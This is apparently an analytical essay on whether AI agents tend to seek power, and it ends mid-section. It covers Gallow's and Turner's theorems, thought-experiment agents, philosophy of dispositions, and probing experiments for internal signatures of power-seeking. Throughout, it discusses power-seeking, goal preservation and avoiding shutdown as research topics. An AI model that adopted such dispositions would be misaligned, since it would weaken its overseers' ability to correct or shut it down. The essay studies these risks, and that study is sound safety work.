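In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow accepts the premise that an agent's goals are drawn at random. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires assign a number to each way the world could turn out. The numbers are independent of one another, and each is distributed symmetrically around the same expected value. Gallow proves that, under these assumptions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts with different expected consequences.

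That result is compatible with the theorems. A random utility function is as likely to rank Pac-Man's ghost above the cherry as below it, yet one of the two fruits ranks highest two-thirds of the time. Critics of Gallow's draft similarly wanted to know how often the best plan includes a step such as improving one's technology, which comparing plans in pairs does not show.

With three or more acts, Gallow does find some biases. If Sia's desires follow a normal distribution, she is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. An act's expected utility is an average over its possible results, and averaging over many results pulls it towards the middle. The spread of the expected utility is proportional to the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities, which is 1 for a certain result, 0.71 for a fair coin toss between two results and 0.5 for four equally likely ones. An act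 with a wider spread is more likely to have the highest expected utility, and also more likely to have the lowest. The effect can be modest. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia chooses among three acts with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%.

Gallow also finds a bias towards acts that lead to more choices, at least if Sia settles on a complete plan at the start and sticks to it. Suppose one prize comes up each day for ten days, and she must take exactly one. Only one of the ten plans takes the first prize, so there is a 90% chance that she waits on the first day. But acts that open up many choices also tend to leave more to chance, which makes them less attractive. In a reply to a critic, Gallow said he had no idea which of these effects would be stronger in a particular case.

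Finally, he finds that in many simple cases Sia is more likely to keep her current desires than to change them. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, dispute the idea behind this bias, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

None of these is a bias towards survival or resources as such. For example, Sia may not know what she would choose after improving her own mind, so improving it could leave more to chance. Gallow concludes that randomly chosen desires give at best weak support to the prediction of catastrophe. His conclusion depends on treating the value of each possible world as independent of the others, and a critic objected that an agent would probably value similar worlds similarly. Gallow asked which distribution people should use instead. The same question applies to Krakovna and Kramar's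 uniform draw, and the answer has to come from what training does.

### Is convergence a fact about the world or about the agent?

Some people think the argument that AI is dangerous doesn't need an account of what AI systems want. Zack M. Davis has described instrumental convergence as a fact about the space of possible plans rather than about "AI psychology". Rob Bensinger gave a fuller version of the argument in 2023. He considers a plan chosen at random, with shorter plans more likely to be chosen, from all the writable plans that would achieve some feat far beyond human ability, such as building a fast whole-brain emulation. Bensinger holds that carrying out the plan would very probably kill everyone.

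If he is right, the danger doesn't depend on the system wanting power. Even a program with no goals would be dangerous if it printed a working plan and someone executed it. Nearly all working plans would be dangerous, so any method that selects plans only by whether they work would usually find a dangerous one.

Turner replied in January 2026 that something still has to select the plan. The environment determines which outcomes are possible and what an agent must give up to get them. For example, a person might stand in a corridor with a one-way door at each end, one leading to a room of apples and the other to a room of bananas. They cannot have both fruits, whatever their preferences, but which door they take depends on what they prefer.

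Turner also separates two claims that people often confuse. Instrumental convergence is the claim that most goals favour similar actions, such as seeking power. Success-conditioned convergence, as Turner calls it, is the claim that most plans that achieve a hard goal involve dangerous behaviour. Bensinger's argument is about the second claim, and it too assumes a way of selecting plans, which is to prefer short ones and keep only those that succeed. A system that was also averse to lying would choose a different plan.

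A system that screens out dangerous plans will succeed less often than one that does not. Turner calls this loss the alignment tax. Its size depends on the environment, but whether a system accepts it depends on how that system chooses plans. If a goal has no safe plan, trying to achieve it is dangerous whichever system does it. If safe plans are easy to find, the danger comes entirely from how the system chooses among plans.

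An example from the video game Montezuma's Revenge supports Turner's side. Turner and Tadepalli suppose that only one of the five possible first moves, climbing down the ladder, keeps the player alive. An agent that assigns rewards to moves will choose one of the four fatal moves under most reward functions. If it assigns rewards to final outcomes instead, it will climb down under most reward functions, because staying alive leads to far more outcomes. Whether the agent tends to stay alive therefore depends on what it evaluates, even when the game is the same.

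One commenter defended the original claim by comparing it to two containers of gas joined by an open sliding door. Very few arrangements of the particles put more than 55% of them on one side. This is a good first explanation of why someone who closes the door will fail to trap more than 55% on one side, even though a device that tracked the particles and moved the door at the right moments could do it. The abundance of dangerous plans might likewise explain why a real system chose one, even though a system that chose otherwise is possible. The commenter claimed only that Turner had not shown AI to be unlike the gas, not that the two are alike. Turner agreed that selection matters more for some tasks than others, but still denied that one could blame the space of programs and not how programs are selected from it.

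The gas explanation works because a person normally moves the door without regard to the particles. Developers do take danger into account when they select systems, since they train and test them partly to make harmful behaviour less likely. Neither side's argument establishes how well this works, which is an empirical question. Turner leaves room for the weaker conjecture that training hard for success will by default produce systems that select dangerous plans, largely because such plans are so common.

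Another commenter questioned the word "psychology". The commenter said that Turner uses it to mean a prior over policies, which is a probability for each way a system might behave, and that this does not directly concern internal computation. For instance, a perfect safety screen just gives every unsafe policy a probability of zero. If the commenter is right, two networks could have the same psychology in this sense even if one compares outcomes and the other runs on habits. So even if Turner is right that selection matters, we can't infer from that what a researcher would find inside a network.

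### Counting the outcomes an agent represents

Turner has also changed position on what the theorems describe. In an early discussion, another researcher objected that the optimal policy for anything like the real world is impossibly complex, and that the goals agents learn may be very different from reward functions. Turner defended optimal policies as a simplification to start from, like a physicist's spherical cow. Turner later called this a serious error. Turner now thinks the theorems are useful for reasoning about what an agent contains, such as an internal utility function that scores the outcomes in the agent's own planning ontology, and not for reasoning about which policy is optimal under a given reward function.

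A planning ontology is the set of categories in which an agent represents possible futures when it plans, and an internal utility function is the way it scores them. The choice of categories affects what share of the possible rankings favors each option. Suppose one agent at the fork represents each of the four resting places separately. Half of the possible rankings put a right-hand corner first, a quarter put the lower left corner first and a quarter put shutdown first. If another agent in the same building represents only the left room, the right room and shutdown, each comes first in a third of the rankings, so the right-hand door no longer has an advantage.

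The revised view also affects an objection that Thorstad calls the Dreamland Problem. He replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can move between freely but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there, so developers could solve the shutdown problem by telling their agents about Dreamland. If this solution seems too easy, that is presumably because a sophisticated agent would see that the states are much alike and value them similarly, in which case the number of states was never a good guide to what the agent would do.

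This defeats any argument that only counts states of the environment. The objection is weaker if we count only the outcomes that an agent distinguishes and scores separately, because Dreamland might then count as one outcome. But the agent might also group together the many futures that staying switched on makes possible. To apply the theorems to a trained network in this way, a researcher would have to find out whether the network plans, which outcomes it distinguishes and how it scores them.

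## What it would mean for an agent to have a power-seeking disposition

Networks that score outcomes in quite different ways can make the same choices for a long time. To see when their choices would differ, we start with agents whose workings we have specified. Each agent below has a map of its building and stands at a fork with two doors. Each door opens onto a lobby, from which the agent can walk to any end state on that side but can't return to the fork. Once it reaches an end state, it must stay there.

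Agent A's one goal is a piece of gold in one of the end states. Agent B gets a bonus for every end state it can still reach after going through a door. Agent C always turns right.

On map 1, the right door leads to three end states, one of which holds the gold, and the left door leads to only one end state. All three agents go right. Map 2 is the mirror image of map 1. A and B go left, and C goes right. On map 3, the right door again leads to three end states, but the gold lies alone on the left. A goes left, while B and C go right.

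No single map could have distinguished all three agents, because there are only two doors and at least two agents must choose the same one. Running them a thousand times on map 1 wouldn't help, although all three look most like power-seekers there. Maps 2 and 3 together are enough to tell them apart. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) likewise argues that two language models can behave identically throughout an evaluation and still have different dispositions.

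B's unusual feature also can't be seen on a single map. On map 1, B's bonus is 3 for the right lobby and 1 for the left, which is also the reward function of an agent that simply likes the right lobby three times as much. On map 2, the extra end states are on the left, so B's bonus moves there, but the other agent still likes the right lobby.

Agent D doesn't yet know which of the four end states is its goal. At the fork it considers all four equally likely, and it will learn which one is its goal only after it goes through a door. D has a 3/4 probability of reaching its goal if it takes the door that leads to three end states, and 1/4 if it takes the other, so it makes the same choices as B on all three maps. B values open options for their own sake, while D values them only as a means to its goal, but their choices on these maps don't show this difference.

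B and D choose different directions on map 4, which has the layout of map 3 plus a sign at the fork showing that D's goal will be the end state on the left. D goes left, while B goes right because it still gets its bonus for end states.

| Agent | Map 1 | Map 2 | Map 3 | Map 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (wants the gold) | right | left | left | left |
| B (bonus for reachable end states) | right | left | right | right |
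| C (always turns right) | right | right | right | right |
| D (learns its goal after the fork) | right | left | right | left |

D goes left as long as it thinks the sign is more likely than not to be correct, while B goes right however reliable the sign is.

A similar problem arises in economics. *Contingent preference for flexibility* (Sadowski, 2013) studies a person who is unsure of her future tastes and therefore prefers menus with more items. Standard models cannot separate what she values from how likely she thinks she is to want it. Sadowski elicits her beliefs by letting her choice of menu depend on facts about the world.

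The same ambiguity could arise for an agent like D. Suppose one such agent gives each of four end states a 1/4 chance of being its goal, but reaching the left one would be worth 4 and reaching any other would be worth 1. A second agent would value reaching each of them at 1, but gives the left one a 4/7 chance of being its goal and the others 1/7 each. Both agents weight the left end state four times as heavily as any other, so without a sign they make the same choice at every fork built from these four end states. We could distinguish them by telling each agent its goal and then seeing how much it would give up to get there.

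Wanting power for its own sake differs from wanting it as a means once the agent knows its task, because B still pursues extra options when D has no further use for them. One commenter on Turner's post *Intrinsic Power-Seeking* saw no real difference between these motives, since any agent that faces unpredictable requests does well to keep some savings or spare computing power. That fairly describes B and D on the first three maps.

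### Triggers and manifestations

Philosophers usually describe a disposition by a triggering condition and a manifestation. A fragile glass is disposed to break when struck. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), everyday words such as "fragile" leave both parts unstated, and the parts can be hard to specify. For instance, it is unclear whether twisting counts as a trigger for fragility, or splintering as a manifestation.

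The term "power-seeking" doesn't specify them either. B is disposed to take the door that leads to more end states whenever the doors differ in that number. D is disposed to take that door if it doesn't know its goal. A takes it only if the gold happens to be there, and few people would call that a disposition to seek power.

On the simplest analysis, a thing is disposed to respond to a trigger in a certain way if and only if it would respond that way if the trigger occurred. This analysis has well-known counterexamples, and each has a counterpart at the fork. A glass in thick packing material is still fragile, although it wouldn't break if struck. Similarly, a guard who stops B whenever it heads for the larger side doesn't change B's bonus.

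Something can also behave as if it had a disposition that it lacks. A styrofoam dish isn't fragile, but it would break if struck near someone who hates the sound and tears up any dish that makes it. Similarly, if an architect always puts more end states on the right, C takes the larger side every time, even though the number of end states plays no part in its choice.

Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, imagines a sorcerer who watches over a fragile glass, ready to make it unbreakable the moment anything strikes it. The glass would not break if struck, but until then it is exactly like the other fragile glasses from the same production line. An overseer could treat B the same way by deleting its bonus whenever it arrives at a fork with unequal sides. Nobody would ever see B take the larger side, yet between forks it would be no different from an unwatched copy.

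Lewis concludes that we should look for a disposition's causal basis. A glass is fragile if it has some intrinsic property such that, if the glass were struck and kept the property for long enough, the striking and the property would together make it break. This correctly counts the sorcerer's glass as fragile, because it has such a property and would lose it only when struck. On its own, the account doesn't deal with the packing material, because a packed glass keeps its structure when struck and still doesn't break. Some philosophers handle that case by adding to the trigger the condition that nothing interferes. We could likewise say that B is disposed to take the larger side when nobody stops it.

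For a neural network, an internal signature would be a measurement of the disposition's causal basis. But things with the same disposition can have different bases. Some objects are fragile because of an irregular atomic structure, and others because of weak bonds between their molecules. One network might choose like B because it counts end states, and another because it has learned a score for each type of floor plan. Researchers who found a signature in the first network but not in the second couldn't conclude that the second lacked the disposition.

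Dispositions also come in degrees, as when one glass is more fragile than another. If B's bonus is 1 per end state, it will accept a toll of up to 2 to go right on map 1. If the bonus is 0.01, it will accept a toll of at most 0.02. The two versions make identical choices when neither door has a toll. Thorstad's objection about catastrophe depends on this difference of degree.

### Whether the disposition belongs to the agent alone

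In 2003 the philosopher Jennifer McKitrick argued that some dispositions are extrinsic, meaning that a perfect duplicate of the object might lack them. One of her examples, borrowed from Sydney Shoemaker, is a key that can open a particular door. If someone changes the lock, the key can no longer open the door, although the key itself hasn't changed. Another example is a city that is vulnerable to air attack until someone builds a defence system outside it.

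Lewis took the opposite view, that exact duplicates under the same laws of nature always have the same dispositions. Park (2017), in *Against Extrinsic Dispositions*, defends this view against McKitrick's examples. He argues that the key keeps its disposition when the lock changes, because it would still open the door if someone put the old lock back. Its shape and solidity enable it to do so, and these do not depend on the lock.

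Park's reply seems to prove too much. Any key would open that door if someone first fitted a matching lock, so the reply implies that every key is disposed to open it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more careful reply, that the key is disposed to open locks of a certain type and keeps that disposition whatever happens to this one door. McKitrick thinks this reply fails too.

We don't need to settle this dispute to answer the question about agents, because both sides agree about what happens to the key and disagree only about how to describe it. We can describe B as disposed to gain power at forks. That disposition depends on the building as well as on B, like the key's disposition to open this door. Or we can describe B as disposed to take whichever door leads to more end states on its map, which is like the key's disposition to open locks of a certain type. Only the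 second kind of disposition could have its whole basis inside the agent.

### The two-environment argument

A short argument shows why the building can't be left out of a claim about gaining power:

1. Whether an act gains power depends on the environment's transitions.
2. An agent can be in the same internal state in environments with different transitions.
3. So no internal state is enough to guarantee that the agent's acts really gain power.

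The first premise follows from Turner and colleagues' definition, which ranks actions by the POWER of the states they lead to. For the second premise, suppose B is at the fork on map 1 and about to go right. If rewards are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, a lobby with three end states has a POWER of 3/4 and a lobby with one has a POWER of 1/2. Now suppose that builders have secretly swapped what lies behind the two doors. B has the same floor plan and has seen nothing new, so its internal state is the same and it takes the same step. That step leads to the lobby with a POWER of 3/4 in the original building, but to the lobby with a POWER of 1/2 in the altered one.

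Giving B a better memory wouldn't help, since the builders could have come after its last visit. One could rule out such cases by considering only buildings whose floor plans are accurate. An internal state might then guarantee a gain in power in those buildings. But a floor plan's accuracy depends on the building as well as the plan, so the guarantee would still depend partly on something outside the agent.

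The argument also applies to goals other than power. No internal state guarantees that A will get gold, since someone may have swapped it for painted lead. An agent can more easily be wrong about power, though, because power depends on everything beyond the door. One locked door several rooms further on can reduce the agent's options without changing anything it can see from the fork.

The argument rules out only an internal signature that guarantees an agent will gain power in every environment. A signature could still show what the agent is trying to do, or that it is much more likely to gain power in the environments it usually encounters.

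### Seeking what the agent takes to be power

A natural reply is that an agent's model of its options is inside the agent. When B took the wrong door in the altered building, its model still included three end states on the right, so B was seeking power as its model represented it, just as in the original building. A tendency to seek what the agent believes is power could therefore have an internal basis, even if a tendency to gain actual power could not.

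We can test this reply by varying the floor plan and the building separately. In every case, one side has three end states and the other has one, and the agent can't look behind the doors.

| More end states on the plan | More end states in the building | B's choice | Does B gain power? | C's choice | Does C gain power? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | yes | right | yes |
| right | left | right | no | right | no |
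| left | right | left | no | right | yes |
| left | left | left | yes | right | no |

B and C each reach the lobby with more POWER in two of the four cases, so we can't distinguish them by their success rates. But B always follows the plan, while C never responds to it. If we corrected a false plan before B chose, B would switch doors. This is good evidence that B's choice depends on a model of its options, and that model is part of B even when it is wrong.

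So the reply works for B, but it leaves open what the model represents. B counts reachable end states, which is different from measuring POWER. Suppose the right lobby leads to one of three end states at random, while in the left lobby the agent can choose between two. B goes right because it can reach more end states that way. But it can't control which one it gets, so the right lobby has a POWER of 1/2, while the left lobby has a POWER of 2/3. B therefore chooses the action that seeks less POWER, even though it has no false beliefs. A claim that an agent seeks believed power has to specify what the agent is estimating.

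It can also be hard to tell what a number inside a network represents. Suppose that in every building used for training, the number of lamps above a door matches the number of end states behind it. A network trained there may contain a number that always equals both, and no test in those buildings could show whether it is a count of options or a count of lamps. Researchers would have to hang extra lamps over the door with fewer end states behind it and see whether the number, and the network's choice, changed.

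Theories of belief also differ on whether a belief has to be a separate item inside the agent. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) compares theories of belief and desire that require progressively more internal structure, and finds that language agents can have beliefs and desires on almost all of them. Dispositionalists think that believing something consists in having suitable dispositions across actual and possible circumstances. On some versions, these include dispositions to have other mental states as well as dispositions to behave. Representationalists require more internal structure than dispositionalists do.

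If the dispositionalists are right, B could believe that the right door leads to more options without any single pattern of activations representing that belief. Its choices would still have causes inside the network, but those causes might be spread out and differ from one fork to the next. A researcher looking for a single signature needs the network to fit something closer to the representationalist picture, and we can't assume it does just because it behaves like B.

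### What a signature would have to do

A useful signature of a disposition like B's must be readable from the network's activations, predict a choice before the agent makes it, and help cause that choice. It must also be distinct from general competence and stable across environments. A measurement can meet some of these requirements and fail others, as the example of the agents at the fork shows.

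Readability is the easiest to check. A researcher could train a probe to read the difference in the number of end states between the two sides, then test it on new maps, since it could have memorised the answer for each training map. But passing this test shows little about disposition, since the same probe might work on A.

To test prediction, a researcher needs to take the reading while the agent is still at the fork, because once it has entered the lobby with three end states, its activations will probably reflect where it is. Even at the fork, a signal that means only "about to turn right" predicts C's choices perfectly, so the maps should have the larger side on the left as often as on the right.

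The most informative cases are those in which the network miscounts. Suppose there are two end states on the left and three on the right, but a probe of a network like B shows five on the left. If the network goes left, it has followed its internal count rather than the map. If it goes right, the probe has probably found a number that the network doesn't use at the fork.

To test for causation, the researcher changes only the internal count of end states. If the map shows three end states on the right and one on the left, raising the internal count for the left to five should make B go left. The same change should have no effect on C, or on A if it already knows where the gold is. The researcher should also shift the activations equally far in random directions, to check that the size of the change doesn't explain the effect. A positive result would be direct evidence of a causal basis in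 Lewis's sense, because it would show that an internal property and the fork together produce the choice.

*Functional Emotion Without Character* proposes a more demanding experiment, which we could adapt to B. The researcher disturbs the agent for some time, then stops and checks whether its old choices return in comparable situations that don't repeat the original prompt or reward cue. The experiment needs a control that behaved the same way during the evaluation but acquired that behavior differently. For B, the control could be an agent that takes the larger side only because it is prompted to. If the old pattern returns in B but not in the control, that would suggest the pattern belongs to B and doesn't depend on the prompt.

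Competence is a problem because an agent has to understand its surroundings to gain power in them reliably. A signal of how well a network reads maps might be strong in A, B and D and weak in an agent that chooses at random. In a mixed group of agents, that signal could correlate with gaining power without reflecting a disposition to seek it. Success at persuasion tasks similarly depends on both skill and inclination. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give the example of an AI system that communicates very well but is less likely to succeed at these tasks because it has little tendency to manipulate people.

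An agent as skilled as B could instead be penalized for each end state it can reach, and would then always take the side with fewer. It would need the same count that B needs, and a probe could read that count just as well. Changing the count would also change its choice, but in the opposite direction. The count alone therefore isn't enough to be the signature of a disposition to seek power. The signature must also include how the network uses the count, so that a higher count for one side makes the agent more likely to go there.

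Finally, the signature has to hold when the environment changes. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) argues that researchers can see an artificial agent's psychological structure only by sampling its behaviour under systematically varied conditions. Internal measurements need the same variety. A signal for "right" looks like a sign of power-seeking on map 1 but fails on map 2, while a signal for "gold" passes on both and fails on map 3. If the number in B's network turns out to be a count of lamps, it will pass on every map where the lamps stay in place and fail when they are moved.

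Each environment that researchers add can rule out another explanation, but they can't test every environment. They also can't require a signature to guarantee actual gains in power in every building, because the two-environment argument shows that none could. They can test whether the same feature still tracks the options in the agent's own model, and still moves its choice towards the side with more of them, when the layout, the task and the appearance of the building change.

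## Whether agents represent the value of keeping options open

We built a count of reachable end states into Agent B. A network trained only to earn reward might develop something similar. The candidate signature is an internal quantity that tracks a state's value across many goals, not just the agent's current one.

### Option value and current value

Many agents trained by reinforcement learning estimate a state's current value, which is how much reward they can expect from that state under their present goal. Current value can rank states in the opposite order to POWER. Suppose that only shutdown gives a reward on the map with the fork, and that it gives 1 per step. At γ = 0.9, being shut down is then worth 10, and a corner of either room is worth 0 because no path leads from the rooms to shutdown.

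| State | Current value if only shutdown pays | Current value if only the lower right corner pays | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | 10 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Lower left corner | 0 | 0 | 0.588 |
| Lower right corner | 0 | 10 | 0.667 |

Shutdown has the lowest POWER on the map, but it has the highest current value when the goal rewards only shutdown. Moving the reward to the lower right corner changes the current values but not the POWER. Like POWER, a signal for option value should hold steady when the agent gets a new goal in the same building and fall when someone locks a door, even one the agent doesn't need.

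For one type of agent, expected reward and option value are nearly the same. Agent D learns its goal only after going through a door, so the value of a door to D is how well D could do on the other side, averaged over its possible goals. POWER is the same kind of average. Until D learns its goal, an ordinary estimate of expected reward is therefore also an estimate of option value. Afterwards, D's expected reward depends on a single goal, so a signal that still tracked the number of open options would represent something in addition to expected reward.

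### Value signals in language models

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for internal estimates of success in language models solving problems with checkable answers. They define the value of a partial solution as the probability that the model will reach the correct answer if it continues from there.

Xu and colleagues trained a two-layer network, or probe, to read this value from the activations at one layer. They used temporal-difference learning, which trains each prediction to match the next one and only the last to match the actual result. If the probe gives a solution a 40% chance of success and then a 70% chance one step later, training pulls the two numbers together. They then tested the probe on the question alone, before the model had written anything. When they removed the inputs with the smallest weights, the probe did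 about as well with under 1% of the activations as with all of them. They call the remaining activations "value neurons".

Value neurons predict modestly well whether a model will solve a problem. Across four models and two benchmarks, in about 67% of comparisons they ranked a problem the model went on to solve above one it failed, where guessing would give 50%. The length of the question alone gave 62%, and for the smallest model it predicted success better than the value neurons did on both benchmarks.

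Removing value neurons had a much larger effect. In layer 2 of a 7-billion-parameter model, Xu and colleagues zeroed the 1% of activations that the probe relied on most. Accuracy on the maths benchmark MATH500 fell from 75.2% to 37.0%. Accuracy was 77.0% after they zeroed a random 1%, and 76.4% after they zeroed the activations that a next-word probe relied on most. Accuracy on two tests of factual recall changed by less than four percentage points, so the damage was not general.

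Xu and colleagues describe these experiments as preliminary. A probe trained on other solutions might select different neurons, and the selected ones may overlap with activations that are simply very large. Some of their results strengthen the second concern. When they zeroed layer 3 neurons chosen by Wanda, a method that takes activation size into account, accuracy fell to 48.2%. In layer 5, zeroing the value neurons reduced accuracy to 1.2%. A model that had lost only its estimate of success could presumably still do some algebra, so the zeroing probably removed other things as well.

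The same study reports "dopamine neurons" in the model, named after brain cells that respond when a reward is better or worse than expected. To find them, Xu and colleagues restarted the model several times from the end of each paragraph of a solution and measured how the share of correct answers changed from one paragraph to the next. A probe could detect the large changes from a similarly small set of activations. When the researchers used the probe to choose among four candidate continuations at each step, accuracy on MATH500 averaged 72.3% across three models, compared with 66.1% for a random choice.

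The value neurons for maths problems, simpler arithmetic problems and science questions overlap more than chance would predict, especially the few most important ones. The overlap doesn't show that these neurons represent option value, because the same neurons can estimate value separately for each kind of problem. Each estimate concerns only the current problem. If a model has finished a correct derivation and only has to copy out the answer, its value is close to 1, although hardly any choices remain. An estimate of option value would have to cover problems the model might face but doesn't. For example, if a model took notes on a long document before learning which question it must answer, a signal for option value would be higher for notes that would let it answer more of the possible questions.

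Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, come somewhat closer with a task that has no reward. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as combinations of a few features out of many. In a simple game with rewards, one feature in Llama 3 70B correlated at 0.58 with temporal-difference errors, and switching it off made the model play worse. They then showed the model a random walk on a graph with three tightly connected clusters and asked it to predict each next node. From the middle layers onward, a linear probe could identify the bottleneck nodes between clusters. Other features resembled a successor representation, which records the expected number of future visits to each state, with later visits counting for less.

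A successor representation doesn't depend on any reward, and it can be used to quickly compute what the current policy would earn under any reward function. But it describes only where the current policy will lead, while POWER depends on where the agent could choose to go. The discounted visits add up to 1/(1 − γ) from every starting state. If rewards are independent and average 1/2, the current policy therefore earns the same amount on average from every state, and the differences in option value disappear. To capture those differences, the model would also have to represent the best route for each goal.

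### Goals with several alternatives

Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, trained agents at DeepMind in XLand, a large family of simulated 3D worlds. A goal in XLand can offer alternatives, such as putting a black pyramid either on an orange floor or near a yellow sphere. The agent's network estimates the value of the whole goal and of pursuing each alternative until the end of the episode.

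For an agent that plays perfectly, the whole goal is worth at least as much as its best alternative, because any plan that achieves an alternative also achieves the goal. The trained agent's value estimates satisfied this condition about 90% of the time for goals with two or three alternatives. The estimates could also change the agent's course. In one episode, the agent was heading for the orange floor when it saw the yellow sphere after about 2.5 seconds. Its estimate for the sphere alternative jumped, the estimate for the whole goal rose with it, and the agent took the pyramid to the sphere instead.

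This is an early example of a network comparing the values of several options, but Stooke and colleagues built in much of the comparison. Their architecture estimates the value of each alternative separately, and an extra term in the training objective discourages the network from valuing the whole goal below any of them. This condition depends only on the best alternative. If two alternatives are worth 5 and 4, an estimate of 5 for the whole goal meets the condition, and would still do so without the worse alternative. An estimate of option value should usually fall when an alternative is removed. The comparison is also limited to alternatives within a single goal.

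Two further findings suggest that the agent didn't keep track of its other options. Stooke and colleagues tested whether they could tell from its activations which conditions in its goal currently held, such as whether the pyramid was near the sphere. They could for the alternative the agent was pursuing, but not for all the alternatives together. They also put the agent in a world where a chasm separated it from its target. It should have built a ramp across, but it fell in and could not get out.

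Every place in the training worlds had an exit, and Stooke and colleagues suggest that the agent assumes it cannot get trapped. The mathematics of POWER suggests why the agent would not have learned otherwise. When an agent can undo its moves, neighbouring states have nearly the same POWER at a high discount rate, so training in such worlds does little to teach a network to track POWER.

### Agents built to estimate their own control

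Some agents contain an estimate of their options because their designers built it in. *Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016) defines an option as a way of behaving that ends in some final state. On a small grid, the agent has 30 numbered options, picks one at random and follows it. A second part of the program predicts which option the agent followed from where it ended up. The agent gets more reward when this prediction gives the correct option a higher probability, so it learns to make its options end in different places. If all 30 lead to distinct places, the reward approaches log₂ 30, or about 4.9 bits. If ten options lead to each of only three places, the best possible average is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits.

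This reward is, on average, an estimate of empowerment, the measure of control that doesn't depend on goals. In the version that also learns which options to try, the program keeps a running estimate of the reward it can expect from each state, because subtracting this estimate from the reward makes learning less noisy. The network therefore contains an explicit estimate of the agent's control in each state, but the agent doesn't necessarily seek out states where the estimate is high. Gregor and colleagues present doing so as a separate use of the method.

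*Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* describes an agent that does use such a number. In this 2022 study, the agent moves through a grid of four rooms by computing the five-step empowerment of every cell it could enter next and choosing the cell with the highest. Both programs calculate their own control, but only this agent is disposed to increase it.

Other designs fall in between. *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment* (2019) combines reward and empowerment into a single value, with adjustable weights on each. With all the weight on empowerment, values are high where the agent can reach many cells and low in corners and dead ends. With mixed weights, it would be hard to tell from the final value alone how much came from each. Ringstrom and Schrater (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Compositionality,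 Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes*, use no rewards. Their planner stores, for each goal, the probability of achieving it from each state without breaking a constraint. Averaging these probabilities over goals would give a form of option value, but an agent can store them all and look up only the one it needs, without ever computing the average.

Even among agents built to keep their options open, it matters which measure of control they use. *Intrinsically motivated option learning* (2022) notes that the original version of empowerment assumes the agent chooses its actions without regard to its current state. Gregor and colleagues built a grid where this assumption makes a large difference. A narrow corridor leads to an open square, whose cells alternate between those where only sideways moves are safe and those where only vertical moves are. Any other move sends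 the agent to a corner that it will rarely escape. Moves sometimes fail, so an agent that commits to a sequence in advance soon loses track of which kind of cell it is on. By the original measure, the square therefore offers little control, and an agent would do better to stay in the corridor. An agent that chooses each move based on its current cell can cross the square safely and reach many parts of it, so the square offers more control by a measure that takes the current state into account. A probe for one measure could therefore miss an agent that represents the other.

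### What a world model leaves open

A network with no built-in estimate of the value of keeping options open might still contain everything needed to compute one. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a model of its environment, in the sense that someone could reconstruct the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's choices alone.

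The method offers the agent bets. Suppose a door sticks, and we want to know how likely the agent thinks it is to open when pushed. We give the agent a goal it can achieve in two ways. It can ring a red bell and then push the door ten times, succeeding if the door opens at most k times, or it can ring a green bell first and succeed if the door opens more than k times. A competent agent rings green when k is low and red when k is high. If it switches at around k = 3, the door probably opens about three times in ten.

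If P is the true probability of a transition, the error of the estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Here n is the largest number of steps in the goals the agent can handle, and δ is its failure rate compared with a perfect agent. For P = 1/2 and n = 51, the error is at most 0.10 for a perfect agent and 0.14 for one with a failure rate of one half. Richens and colleagues also tested the idea on random environments with 20 states. Their agents failed completely at some goals of every length, so the guarantee didn't apply. But the average error was low, and it shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals. The result doesn't extend to agents that care only about the next step, which can be optimal even when their choices give no information about the transition probabilities.

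Anyone who has the transition probabilities can compute POWER, so a researcher could approximately recover the options in an environment from the policy of a sufficiently general agent. But the researcher would be doing that computation. Richens and colleagues state that their theorem proves that the policy encodes a model, "not its specific use". Agent A, for example, has a map of the building and wants only the gold. We could count the end states on A's map, although A never does.

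The theorem also assumes that the agent can get from every state to every other, which rules out shutdown and other irreversible transitions. These create the largest differences in POWER between states. Without them, POWER is almost the same in all states when γ is close to 1, so an estimate of it has little variation to track. The theorem's error bound is also too loose for rare events. For a transition with a probability of 1 in 100, the bound at n = 51 is about 0.02 even for a perfect agent, so the recovered model could miss the transition entirely.

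*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) later extended the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and agents that cannot fully observe their surroundings. The extension shows that a recoverable model may bear little resemblance to a map in the agent's head. The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. In that case the agent can do no better than ring the right bell and then wander at random, which can still succeed because the goals in the proof have no time limit. Only its choice of bell shows what it knows about the door. Cifuentes points out that such an agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has done so.

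Studies of Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets, give more direct evidence that trained networks use such models. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) partly reverse-engineers a network that learned the game without a built-in planner. Particular groups of activations store the direction in which the network will push a box from each square. The connections between them encode how each move changes a position, which is part of a transition model. The network extends its plans forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and it can prune a failing plan so that another emerges.

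*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested whether such plans control behaviour. The researchers used directions found by probes to alter the plan in a Sokoban agent's activations, which made the agent adopt and carry out worse plans. The agent acts on these representations of future moves, but they serve one goal. Sokoban also requires keeping some options open, because a box pushed into a corner can't be pulled out. However, avoiding corners helps to solve the current puzzle, so a signal that marks them as bad could be part of the agent's value estimate for that puzzle.

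### The same estimate with the opposite sign

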